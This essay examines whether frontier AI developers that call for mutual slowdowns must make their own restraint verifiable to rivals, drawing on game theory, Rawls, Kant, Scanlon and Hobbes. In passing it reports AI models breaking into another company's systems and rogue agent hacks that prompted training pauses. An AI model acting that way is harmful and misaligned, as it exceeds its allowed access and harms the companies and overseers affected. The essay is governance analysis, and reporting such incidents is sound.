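# Whether AI developers who seek mutual restraint must make their own restraint verifiable to competitors

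## What it means to make restraint checkable

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Training starts with a long pretraining stage, in which a model learns to predict text, followed by post-training, which shapes how the model behaves. During 2026, the leaders of some of these companies began to argue for restraint, which means holding back capabilities for the sake of safety. Many of them mean pacing, which is milder than a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes pacing as taking adequate time to align and safeguard models while training and technical progress continue. In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable".

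Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says the company expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. A claim is verifiable if someone can check it without taking the developer's word for it. When a company sets this condition for others, it raises the questions of whether the company must meet the same standard and who should do the checking.

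### Why developers race, and how they hold back

US developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, by Amodei's estimate in ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), so a company that pauses for a few months can lose its position. That position is worth a great deal of money. Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 raised $81 billion. AI also increasingly does the work of building AI. By May 2026 Claude, Anthropic's model, was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, which suggests that whoever has the best model may also improve fastest. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", that describes "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face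 prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Developers have tried or proposed several kinds of restraint. A developer can delay a training run, as Anthropic did when it moved the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January. It can accept a compute cap, a limit on the computation it spends on one training run or on AI research as a whole. It can observe a waiting period before using a new model to help build later ones. Anthropic is trying 14-day waiting periods, and Amodei has proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days. A developer can also limit internal use more broadly by keeping a finished model away from some of its staff or tasks.

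These measures differ considerably in how much they slow a company down, and the length of a delay is a poor guide to its effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Using its model, the group estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because other research continues in the meantime. It estimates that a 14-day waiting period, maintained the whole time AI is taking over AI research, would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is somewhat too low, and Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial". A rival therefore can't judge how much Anthropic has given up from the dates alone.

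### Holding back and letting others see it

The duty to hold back is easy to confuse with the duty to let others see that one is holding back.

A developer can restrain itself without letting rivals check, and it can let outsiders check its work without restraining itself. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own. It disclosed the pause afterwards, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, so no rival could have relied on it while it lasted, whatever it did for safety. In the autumn, Anthropic invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to review internal data and interview staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models'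 ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

The duties also have different justifications. The reason to hold back is that the technology is dangerous, which would apply even to a company with no competitors. Developers have reason to show their restraint because other people need to know about it before deciding how to act. Holding back delays a developer's work, and showing that it has done so may also expose secrets. A developer might accept the first duty and refuse the second, for instance because the records that would prove a pause would also reveal how it trains its models. When Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Nolan, asks for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", he is asking developers both to hold back and to show that they are doing so.

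### The parts of a verifiable claim

A claim of restraint that others can check has four parts: what the developer claims, what evidence supports it, who examines the evidence, and what happens if the claim is false. Anthropic's six-week delay is a useful example because it sounds simple.

A claim of restraint needs a baseline, because a delay can only be measured against an earlier plan. It also needs a clear boundary between the work that stopped and the work that continued. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would now spend the time and computing power on post-training, as part of its natural cycle. Outsiders can't tell that ordinary gap from a real pause. An agreement among several developers needs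 still more detail, including what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates, all of which Anthropic itself lists.

To tell the pause from the gap, an examiner would want the original schedule, a record of what the company's chips did during those weeks, and probably conversations with staff. In *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) call for evidence of compliance that is impossible to counterfeit and that several parties can audit independently. A schedule that the company could have rewritten afterwards does not meet that standard. Anthropic also mentions a lower one, detectability, which can be read as having a good chance of noticing a forbidden training run without being able to confirm that there is none. It considers even this much harder for AI than for other technologies, because a training run is far easier to hide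 than a missile silo.

Rivals, outside evaluators, governments and the public could each plausibly check a developer's restraint. Rivals need to learn of a breach early enough to change their own plans. Outside evaluators can look at material that a competitor should not see, especially if they work inside the company with employee-like access, but then the rival has to trust the evaluator. Governments can compel disclosure and punish lies. The public, including customers and investors, can withdraw its goodwill or money, though it sees mostly what the company chooses to publish. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal, would have developers stop certain work whenever a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. It has four versions, which match these audiences fairly well. One relies on an agreement among developers, one on a single auditor for all of them, one on law, and one on public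 pressure.

Announcements can most easily be vague about the consequences of a false claim. Another commenter in the LessWrong thread supposed that if Anthropic were using the pause as cover for racing ahead, someone would blow the whistle. That may be right, but a rival cannot count on an unknown employee to do so. An agreement between competitors allows a more definite sanction, because the others can start racing again if one of them makes a false claim.

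Developers have three usual ways to supply the evidence. In compute disclosure, a developer declares its chips or its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In a third-party audit, an outsider examines records, facilities or staff. In a transparency report, the developer publishes its own account. These methods can be combined. For example, in *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) analyses a scenario in which the United States and China each declare their compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited clusters.

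A transparency report reaches the most people, but on its own it proves the least. In November 2026 OpenAI suggested that AI capability thresholds might be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and published its own figures. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展"踩刹车"* (2026), noted that the figures came from OpenAI's internal codebase, so outsiders could not verify them. Rivals therefore had to take OpenAI's word for the figures. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also conceded that the measure is hard to compare between laboratories.

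### The assurance problem

A simple game illustrates why a rival's doubts matter so much. Two developers each decide whether to restrain themselves or race, without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is developer A's payoff, and the second is developer B's.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both developers do best if both restrain. But a developer that restrains alone gets 0, while one that races gets at least 2 whatever the other does. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a trust dilemma. It has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and mutual racing, because in each, neither side gains by switching alone.

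A's choice depends on what A believes about B. Let *p* be the probability, in A's eyes, that B restrains. Restraint then gives A an expected payoff of 4*p*, and racing gives 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Restraint is the better choice when

4*p* > 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* > 2/3.

This figure is the assurance threshold. If A thinks it 60% likely that B will hold back, A races, even though A would prefer that both held back. B reasons the same way about A. Two well-meaning companies can therefore race only because each doubts the other's restraint, and either can reduce the other's doubt by making its own restraint visible.

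An imperfect inspection can still raise A's confidence above the threshold. Suppose A thinks there is a 50% chance that B is restraining itself, and the inspection passes 90% of developers that are restraining themselves and 30% of those that are secretly racing. If B passes, A's probability rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 75%, which is above the threshold. If the inspection passed half of the secret racers, a pass would raise A's probability to only about 64%, and A would still race.

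The threshold depends on how bad mutual racing would be. If mutual racing is worth 1 to each side instead of 2, because it is more likely to end in disaster, the threshold falls from two thirds to one half. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which concerns a race between states to build superintelligence, argues more generally that the worse mutual racing is compared with mutual restraint, the less certainty each side needs, so verification could be far from perfect and still make cooperation possible.

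This result depends on the payoff for racing alone, which is 3 in the table. If that payoff were 5 and the others stayed the same, restraint would have the higher expected payoff only if 4*p* > 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which requires *p* > 2. Since no probability exceeds 1, no belief about the rival would make restraint the better choice in a single round. Even a developer certain of its rival's restraint would get 5 by racing and only 4 by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and if an inspection proved B's restraint beyond doubt, A would learn only that it could race alone.

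Writers on the AI race disagree about which of the two games it resembles. Axios calls the companies' position a "classic prisoner's dilemma". *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives the same result in a formal model of competing economies. It assumes that each values its own capability minus some multiple of its opponent's, so whoever pauses alone loses ground by definition. *The Manhattan Trap* objects that a race which may end in loss of control over AI is not worth winning on those terms. The answer depends on how much a developer thinks it would gain by winning, and *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) is probably right that the outcome in formal models of such races depends on the parameters. Anthropic's offer to slow down if others do so fits the assurance game, while its warning that the incentive to "defect quietly is enormous" fits the prisoner's dilemma. Rivals cannot observe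 a company's real payoffs, and a company in a prisoner's dilemma has every reason to talk as if it were in an assurance game.

Checking regains its value in the prisoner's dilemma once the game repeats, because each side can then respond to cheating, and that value depends on how quickly a check exposes a breach. Suppose both developers agree to restrain, and each will race permanently once it discovers that the other has cheated. Restraint yields 4 a round. Secret racing yields 5 a round until discovery and 2 a round after that. If each developer values the next round at 90% of the present one, and discovery takes *k* rounds, restraint yields at least as much as cheating when 4 ≥ 5 − 3(0.9)^*k*, which holds if discovery takes ten rounds or fewer. If discovery never comes, cheating always yields more.

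The calculation assumes that there will be later rounds in which to respond, but in AI a hidden lead might settle the contest first. Gan models this risk with two countries that agree to pause. At the start, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so after 24 months catching up would take only 5.74 months, leaving the leader less time to notice and react. With Gan's illustrative numbers, a voluntary agreement can hold for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Gan assumes the payoffs and models states rather than companies, but companies a few months apart would, if anything, have less time to respond.

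*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised with staff in September 2026 the possibility of a voluntary safety pause coordinated with rival laboratories. The same month, a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) called on all frontier laboratories to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could independently verify. Anthropic has put off its next pretraining run until January, so its competitors must already decide how far to believe a claim of restraint.

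## The case that whoever seeks mutual restraint owes rivals proof

Anthropic's competitors cannot see whether its delay is real, but Anthropic could show them, and on one view it owes them that proof. A company that offers to slow down if its rivals do is asking them to stake their market position on its conduct, and it holds nearly all the records that would reveal that conduct. If it keeps those records closed, it is partly responsible for their doubt and can hardly blame the race on their mistrust. This view does not depend on suspecting the company of lying, because even an honest company owes its rivals a way to tell it from a dishonest one.

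Four separate arguments support this view. They rest on different premises, and they do not all support a duty to rivals.

### Where the view comes from

In AI, the view began as advice about the companies' own interests. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI, argued that competition could push companies to spend less on safety than they themselves would like. They found that companies are more likely to cooperate on safety when they trust one another, when they share large gains from cooperation or large losses from its failure, and when a company loses little by cooperating alone and gains little by exploiting the others. Trust here is the probability *p* of the assurance game, and a company can raise it by sharing information about itself. A company that visibly trusts another more also gives the other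 a reason to trust it more in return.

Askell and colleagues asked companies to open more of their work to scrutiny. They wrote that where regulation is missing, companies "need to be able to provide information to one another" to show that they follow appropriate norms. Their modest suggestions were that companies publish the principles behind their decisions, explain why they release or withhold a model, admit visitors to their laboratories, and pay outsiders to find flaws.

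A year later, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), written by 59 people from companies, universities and research institutes, made ten recommendations for making developers' claims checkable by others. These were partly meant to help a developer verify that its competitors will follow best practices instead of cutting corners. The paper called for a task force on how to conduct and fund third-party audits, for security features in AI chips, and for at least one laboratory to measure the computing power behind a single project in great detail. Neither paper was mainly about pauses, although Askell and colleagues count a willingness to delay a release or abandon a project as part of responsible development.

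The proposals have since grown into a small field of engineering, which Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* traces to the 2020 paper. Amodo builds verification hardware, so it has an interest in the field's success. Amodo reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI, which the 2020 paper had recommended. Amodo is building a pilot on a rack of NVIDIA chips that would check a developer's declared computations by repeating them. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed with a government-funded team of attackers who control the test plan and publish failures as well as successes. Amodo says engineers still need companies and governments to tell them which claims matter most.

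### Isolation and assurance

Advice about interests does not establish a duty, but the philosopher John Rawls helps explain why one might arise. *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls 1999) takes from the economist Amartya Sen a distinction between two problems of cooperation. In an isolation problem, people decide separately and rationally, and the result is worse for all of them than some other course. The prisoner's dilemma is the general case, and the remedy is to find a binding agreement that would be best for everyone. In an assurance problem, the parties already have such an agreement, and each is willing to do its part if the others do theirs, but they lack confidence that the others are doing so.

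Rawls says two things can make a fair arrangement unstable. Self-interest tempts each party to shirk, and the suspicion that others are shirking tempts even honest parties to stop contributing. Suspicion is most harmful where it is dangerous to be the only one keeping the rules. Rawls says this difficulty "plagues disarmament agreements", and that in conditions of mutual fear even just people may remain permanently hostile.

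His remedy is a public authority that can impose penalties. He argues that people in a large community cannot know one another well enough to do without it. He does not ask taxpayers to prove to their neighbours that they have paid. Frontier developers differ because there are only a handful of them and no authority governs them all, least of all across the border between the United States and China. With nobody else to supply assurance, the company whose conduct is in doubt is the most natural one to do so, since it has the evidence.

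Such a company can remove its rivals' suspicion by opening its records, but not their temptation to exploit its restraint, which depends on penalties and on what they stand to gain. Rawls's distinction therefore gives a developer a reason to offer assurance itself while no authority does, and an equally good reason to support creating such an authority.

### Sincerity

Immanuel Kant held that whoever wills an end also wills the necessary means to it that are in their power. Applied to a developer that calls for mutual restraint, the principle yields this argument:

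1. The developer wants its rivals and itself to hold back together.
2. Its rivals will hold back only if they have assurance that it is holding back too.
3. They can get this assurance only if the developer makes its restraint checkable.
4. Whoever wills an end must will the necessary means that are in their power.
5. Therefore the developer must be willing to make its restraint checkable, or else admit that it does not really will mutual restraint.

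This is a strong argument against a company that campaigns for a joint pause but refuses every form of inspection. Askell and colleagues make the related economic point that companies which would gain from cooperation should be willing to pay for credible demonstrations that they intend to cooperate. A company that won't pay for any gives outsiders some reason to doubt that it wants the cooperation it calls for.

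The third premise is the easiest to attack. Rivals learn about one another from staff who change jobs, from suppliers and from whistleblowers, and governments also have intelligence services. A rival whose assurance threshold is two thirds needs no further proof if it is already 80% confident that the developer is holding back. A government inspectorate might also provide the assurance, without companies having to prove their restraint to each other directly.

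Even if all the premises are true, the developer can either open its records or stop claiming to want mutual restraint. The argument therefore requires only that it be consistent. If Anthropic refused all inspection, its rivals could call it insincere, but this argument alone would not show that it owed them proof.

### Reciprocity

The next argument starts from what a developer asks of others.

1. The developer will not rely on its rivals' word and asks for evidence that they are holding back.
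2. Its reason is that any company in the race has a strong incentive to cheat in secret.
3. That reason applies to the developer as well.
4. Nobody may demand something of others while refusing to do it themselves, if the reason for the demand applies equally to both.
5. Therefore the developer must give its rivals the kind of evidence that it demands from them.

The first two premises fit Anthropic closely, since it has conditionally offered to slow down and has warned about quiet defection. It could try to deny the third by pointing to its safety record, but every competitor can say something similar about itself, and the demand for evidence rests on the assumption that such claims are not enough.

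Rawls's principle of fairness provides a further ground. Under this principle, people who voluntarily accept the benefits of a fair scheme must do their part under its rules, because those who have limited their own freedom to follow the rules have a right to the same restraint from others who benefit. Suppose five developers open their data centres to inspectors and a sixth joins their pact. The sixth would have to admit inspectors too if it accepted the safety and information that the others provided.

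Under this principle, a company acquires the obligation only by accepting the benefits of a scheme that exists, and the developers have so far only discussed one. The scheme must also be just, so a pact that the leading companies used to shut out newcomers would not bind its members, even if they had joined willingly.

The fourth premise forbids a developer to refuse its rivals what it demands of them. A developer can satisfy it by demanding less. If it takes its rivals' announcements on trust, it can fairly ask them to trust its own, although the race would probably continue. More importantly, a developer that demands proof satisfies the premise if it offers to open its records when its rivals open theirs. Reciprocity therefore establishes a duty to match rivals' disclosure but not a duty to disclose first, which critics say would expose honest developers.

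### Reliance on a developer's word

Suppose a developer announces a pause, and a rival believes it and postpones its own training run. If the pause turns out to be a sham, the rival has lost ground in the race and has a complaint of its own. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon explains complaints of this kind in chapter 7 of *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for general agreement, and he defends four such principles about the expectations people raise in others.

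Principle M forbids manipulation. In the wording reproduced in Lee's *Scanlon's Principle M* (2010), one person may not get another to do something by leading them to expect a favour in return that the first person does not intend to do, if the other will foreseeably suffer significant loss. Principle D requires people to take due care not to raise false expectations that others may rely on to their detriment. Principle L requires anyone who has raised an expectation to take reasonable steps to prevent the loss that disappointing it would cause. Only Principle F, the principle of fidelity, requires people to do what they have led others to expect, as Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023) points out. The others allow a warning or compensation instead.

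Principle F applies only when A intentionally leads B to expect that A will do something unless B agrees otherwise. A must know that B wants assurance of this, act in order to provide it, and have good reason to think that it has succeeded. Each must also know that the other understands all this. A is then obliged to do the thing unless B consents to A not doing it or A has some special justification. A promise meets these conditions, but other ways of giving assurance can too.

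From these principles one can build an argument for proof:

1. A developer that tells its rivals it is holding back, so that they will hold back too, invites them to rely on its word.
2. They stand to lose a great deal if its word is false.
3. Whoever invites such reliance owes the other party care that the word is good.
4. Care of this kind includes giving the other party adequate grounds for relying on it.
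5. A competitor's word gives adequate grounds only if someone can check it.
6. Therefore the developer must make its restraint checkable.

Scanlon's principles support the first three premises and together forbid a sham pause. Principle M covers only acts that the other party is "morally free to do or not do". If the dangers of AI already oblige a rival to slow down, M does not forbid tricking it into doing so, but Principle F has no such exception.

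The fourth premise goes beyond Scanlon, whose principles require a developer to be truthful, careful and faithful, but not to hand over evidence. His account of why assurance matters counts slightly against the premise. According to Thomsen (2011), in *Providing Assurance on Scanlon's Account of Promises*, Scanlon thinks people who seek assurance mainly want what they are assured of to be true, and want peace of mind only secondarily. A mother who asks her son to look after his younger brother abroad wants the younger boy to be safe more than she wants to stop worrying. By the same reasoning, a developer that has really paused has already given its rivals what they mainly want, even without proof.

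Belief matters more between competitors than in the family, however, because even a real pause will not lead a rival to hold back if the rival doesn't believe in it. Van Roojen notes in *Scanlon's Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe* that assurance is a kind of belief and needs evidence to be well grounded. We often have evidence for a friend's promise because we know the friend, but we have much less for a competitor's announcement. It is therefore reasonable to extend Scanlon's principles and say that a developer that asks rivals to act on its word should give them grounds to do so, at least when the burden is moderate.

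Lewinsohn (2021), in *Limited Assurance*, raises a deeper objection that threatens Principle F itself. Jacob, a high school senior, wants to calm his father, who fears that he will enlist in a war. Instead of promising not to enlist, Jacob sincerely gives his reasons for staying home: he objects to his country's conduct, he has shin splints, and he plans to attend university with the love of his life. Later the relationship ends, he learns of boots that would protect his legs, and a friend dies in battle. Jacob prepares to enlist. He seems to have met all the conditions of Principle F, yet Lewinsohn denies that he owes it to his father to stay home, though he would if he had promised.

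AI developers tend to give assurances the way Jacob does. When Anthropic says it expects it would slow down if others did, it explains why this would be wise but does not promise to do it. If Lewinsohn is right, the company can change course when its reasons change without breaking a duty to its rivals. Under Scanlon's own theory, as Thomsen explains, speakers can also avoid the duty of fidelity by adding that they may change their minds, and a word like "expects" partly does this. That caveat cannot excuse a false claim about the present. If a company tells its rivals that a cluster of chips is idle this week when it is running, a later change of mind does not make the claim true.

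The philosophers Daniel Friedrich and Nicholas Southwood argue that an invitation to trust creates an obligation, whether or not the other party accepts it. On their account, a developer binds itself as soon as it asks its rivals to trust it, even if none of them do. They are replying to a problem with the view that duties of fidelity come from the expectations we raise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with Scanlon's case of the Profligate Pal, who has broken so many promises that nobody expects him to keep another. If the view is right, the Pal seems to have no duty to keep his next promise, and a developer that no rival believed would owe its rivals nothing, although they would need proof from it most.

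Despite its difficulties, this argument does better than the first two at giving rivals a claim of their own. Van Roojen points out that, under Scanlon's principle, the duty is owed to the particular person who received the assurance. Others may criticise a speaker who breaks their word, but only the recipient can demand an apology or grant forgiveness. A rival that slowed down because of a sham pause would be in the recipient's position.

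### Danger to other people

Competitors are a small fraction of the people whom frontier AI could harm. The last argument begins with everyone else.

1. Those who expose others to a serious danger owe them evidence that they are limiting it.
2. Frontier developers expose a great many people to a serious danger.
3. They offer their restraint as a way of limiting it.
4. Therefore they owe those people evidence of their restraint.

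Brundage and colleagues come close to stating the first premise. They write that people whom AI may affect "deserve" to be able to scrutinise developers' claims, and they call the present lack of information "ethically untenable" given the stakes. They compare AI with flying, where passengers trust an aircraft manufacturer because of the laws, technologies and institutions that surround it, and its publicity about safety would not be enough. Rawls gives the premise a more general basis in a duty of mutual respect, which requires us to be ready to explain our actions, including the relevant facts, whenever they materially affect others' interests.

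A developer might deny the second premise and insist that its models are safe. That claim is difficult to defend for a company that has called for restraint because of the danger, and it is not easy for other developers to defend after OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems.

The argument most directly supports a duty to the public, though, and a developer could meet that duty without showing its rivals anything. Air passengers want someone competent to examine the aircraft, but they do not need the manufacturer to show its designs to a competitor. Similarly, a regulator or an auditor could examine a developer's records and publish the result.

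If the race itself is part of the danger, and will continue until rivals have assurance, then a developer may have to assure its rivals in order to protect the public. The rivals would receive the evidence, but the developer would owe it to everyone, so two developers could not release each other from the duty by agreeing to stop checking each other. Under Principle F they could, because each can release the other by consent.

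### Two objections

Critics can object that proof is only a means, so the duty to provide it is only as strong as the chance that it will work. This is true of the argument from sincerity, and the strength of that duty can be roughly calculated. Askell and colleagues suggest that a company should invest in cooperation to the degree that doing so raises its chance of capturing the gains. In the assurance game described earlier, each developer is better off by 2 if both restrain than if both race. Suppose that both will race unless they reach an agreement, and that opening its records would raise the chance of an agreement from 20% to 50%. Opening them is then worth 0.3 × 2, or 0.6, to the developer, which should accept any smaller loss to do so. If the chance would rise only to 25%, the figure falls to 0.1. A sincere developer must therefore be willing to give up less when disclosure is less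 likely to help, but it can refuse to give up anything only if disclosure would make no difference. The benefit to everyone outside the industry would justify a larger loss than the company's own gain does.

The other arguments depend less on whether rivals agree to restraint. A company that demands evidence but refuses to give any is unfair even if no agreement would have followed. One that has invited rivals to rely on its word owes them care whether or not they cooperate, and people in danger have a claim to evidence whatever the rivals do. A developer also can't excuse itself by saying that its rivals will never trust it if its own secrecy causes their distrust.

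The second objection is that the arguments leave open how much proof is enough. A rival could always ask for more, and might do so to learn secrets. Certainty cannot be the standard. Brundage and colleagues define a verifiable claim as one whose likelihood can be assessed with evidence, accept that some important claims cannot be verified, and want people's confidence to be proportional to the evidence. Between rivals, a developer has shown enough once the evidence would raise a reasonable rival's confidence above the assurance threshold.

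That answer is incomplete, because the rival may misstate the payoffs its threshold depends on. Reciprocity usefully limits what the rival can ask for, since it cannot fairly demand more proof than it is prepared to give. Askell and colleagues, who think full openness is rarely appropriate, also recommend that parties increase openness in steps. One developer might declare how many chips it has, wait for its rivals to do the same, and only then let an auditor confirm the count. Each step risks little and shows each company whether the others will reciprocate.

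Evidence for the public needs a different standard, such as the one used in nuclear power and aviation. Companies in those industries prepare an assurance case, a documented argument that links evidence to a main claim, such as that a power plant is safe. A regulator can then accept the case or send it back. An AI developer could make such a case for the claim that it has stopped a certain kind of training. The regulator, rather than a competitor or the developer itself, would decide how much proof was enough.

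### Developers that never asked for restraint

The four arguments apply very unevenly to a developer that has never called for a slowdown. The argument from sincerity does not apply, because the developer has not claimed to want mutual restraint. The argument from reciprocity applies only if the developer demands evidence from others or joins a scheme. It is harder to say whether fairness binds a company that uses its rivals' pause to overtake them. Rawls extends the principle of fairness to people who take advantage of the opportunities a scheme offers, and such a company has arguably done so. But the principle requires people to do the part that the rules assign to them, and a pact among other companies assigns no part to an outsider.

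The argument from reliance can apply to assurances a company gave long before the current debate. In 2018 OpenAI publicly pledged to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. Askell and colleagues cite this pledge as a step against a harmful race. A rival that planned around the pledge could reasonably ask how it would know whether OpenAI was keeping it. A developer that has given no such assurance has not invited reliance, so it owes rivals no proof on this ground.

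Only the argument from danger applies to every frontier developer, because it depends on what a company does to other people rather than on what it has said. A company that stays silent about restraint can therefore avoid most of the duties to rivals that an outspoken company has, but it owes the public the same evidence that it is limiting the danger.

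## The case that the duty depends on what rivals do

Some people think a developer's only duty to its rivals is to reciprocate. On this view, it owes them proof of its restraint if they will give it the same proof, and until they are willing, it can keep its records closed without wronging them. Their main reason is that a company that discloses alone helps competitors who have offered nothing in return and may be racing.

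### Hobbes on going first

Thomas Hobbes gave the classic defence of this view in *Leviathan* (1651). He imagined people living without a government, each free to do whatever he judged necessary to survive. In chapter 14, he argues that it is rational for such people to seek peace as far as they can hope to get it. Each should be willing, "when others are so too", to give up his unlimited freedom and keep only as much liberty against others as he would allow them against himself. If the others keep their freedom, he may keep his, because to give it up alone would be "to expose himself to prey".

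The same difficulty arises in agreements where one side acts first. Hobbes argues that whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will follow, since words are too weak to restrain ambition and greed, and so "does but betray himself to his enemy". He concludes that without a government, any reasonable suspicion makes such an agreement void. Under a government that can compel both sides, the suspicion is no longer reasonable, and whoever agreed to go first must do so.

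Chapter 15, *Of Other Laws of Nature*, makes this a general rule. The laws of nature always bind a person's conscience (*in foro interno*), which means he must want them to take effect. They do not always bind his conduct (*in foro externo*), because someone who kept every promise where nobody else did would ruin himself.

Hobbes offers only limited support to a developer that wants to keep its records closed. He requires an "unfeigned and constant endeavour" towards peace, so a company that lacks sufficient security that others will comply must at least try to create it. Someone who has that security and still does not comply "seeketh not peace, but war". Nobody may enter a peace while reserving a right that he would deny to the others, so a developer may not demand inspections of its rivals while refusing to be inspected itself. Hobbes says that only a new cause of fear, arising after an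 agreement, can make it void. A developer that joined a pause could not abandon it by citing the temptation to cheat, because everyone already knew about that temptation.

Hobbes's fourth law of nature requires those who receive a free gift to give the giver no reasonable cause to regret it. A developer that opens its records to rivals without any agreement has made such a gift. The rivals would not have to open their own records in return, but they would act wrongly if they used what they learned to overtake the developer that had trusted them.

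Hobbes's argument fits AI companies imperfectly. He excuses people from going first because it could kill them, whereas a company that shows an inspector its records risks money and market position. American developers are also already under a government that could compel them all to comply. If they lack security against one another, that is partly because no law yet provides it, and by Hobbes's reasoning they should be asking for one. His account better fits the rivalry between American and Chinese developers, since no common authority governs both.

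### Anthropic's conditional offer

In June 2026 Anthropic took a position close to Hobbes's. It wrote that a slowdown would probably be good if it gave the world more time, but could leave everyone less safe if it just let the least cautious developers catch up. One company could pause alone immediately, but this would "change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that Anthropic wants. Anthropic therefore offers to slow down only if rivals do the same and systems exist that can verify the slowdown.

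In Anthropic's account, a meaningful pause needs several well-resourced developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions, and each must be able to verify that the others have stopped. Anthropic would therefore be subject to checks too. It also lists a trigger, an end and a judge as requirements for any credible pause, and a duty that depends on what rivals do needs the same three things. Without a trigger, every developer can say that the time to stop has not yet come. Without an agreed end, each has to guess when the others will resume. Without a judge, each decides for itself whether its rivals have complied. Hobbes thought nobody was fit to judge his own case, and he also ruled out any arbitrator who stands to gain from one side's victory, which would exclude a competitor, an investor or a major customer.

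Anthropic promised that the Anthropic Institute, which published the essay, would do research and help build the missing tools that would let developers confirm that others have stopped and prevent anyone from using a pause to get ahead in secret. It also promised to bring together policymakers, researchers, civil society and other AI companies, and to publish the results. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that countries can verify limits on a complex technology, but adds that such arrangements took decades to build and that AI developers do not have that long.

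Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, thought the offer was insincere. According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down*, he said Anthropic wanted people to discuss "an option they don't actually plan to take" as it prepared to sell shares. His suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic gives up nothing as long as the offer's condition cannot be met. The best test of its sincerity is whether it helps make the condition achievable, as Hobbes's "unfeigned" endeavour would also require.

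### The employees' letter

"Pacing the Frontier", the petition that employees of the leading companies published on 28 July 2026, addressed the missing systems. The signatories write that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that society "may need the option to buy time". Their one request is that the US government support international work on technical and institutional tools for controlling how fast automated AI research advances. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

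They do not ask any company to slow down now or to open its own records, which helps explain why so many people could sign. Willison (2026) gave the number as 1,324 a few days later, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in remarks published by Axios that the company had helped shape the wording. Support was uneven. A count that Mowshowitz quotes found that about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, against 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind, and he noted that xAI was conspicuously missing.

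The letter makes a Hobbesian appeal to a government for the security that companies cannot give one another. Some signatories wanted to begin with domestic transparency. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI called for more of it about training, internal use of models and the pace of progress, and separately for the capacity to coordinate internationally. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, thought the letter understated the danger and called the phrase "may need" a weasel word. The weak phrasing also doesn't specify when a conditional duty takes effect, so a company can endorse the tools and still deny, at any given moment, that the time has come to use them.

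### Opening up before slowing down

Dario Amodei's essay of September 2026 separates openness from restraint. Amodei proposes three steps for pacing the frontier:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team of outside assessors ongoing, employee-like access. They check whether it follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished models.
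- **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of this are legally difficult and would need government support.
- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

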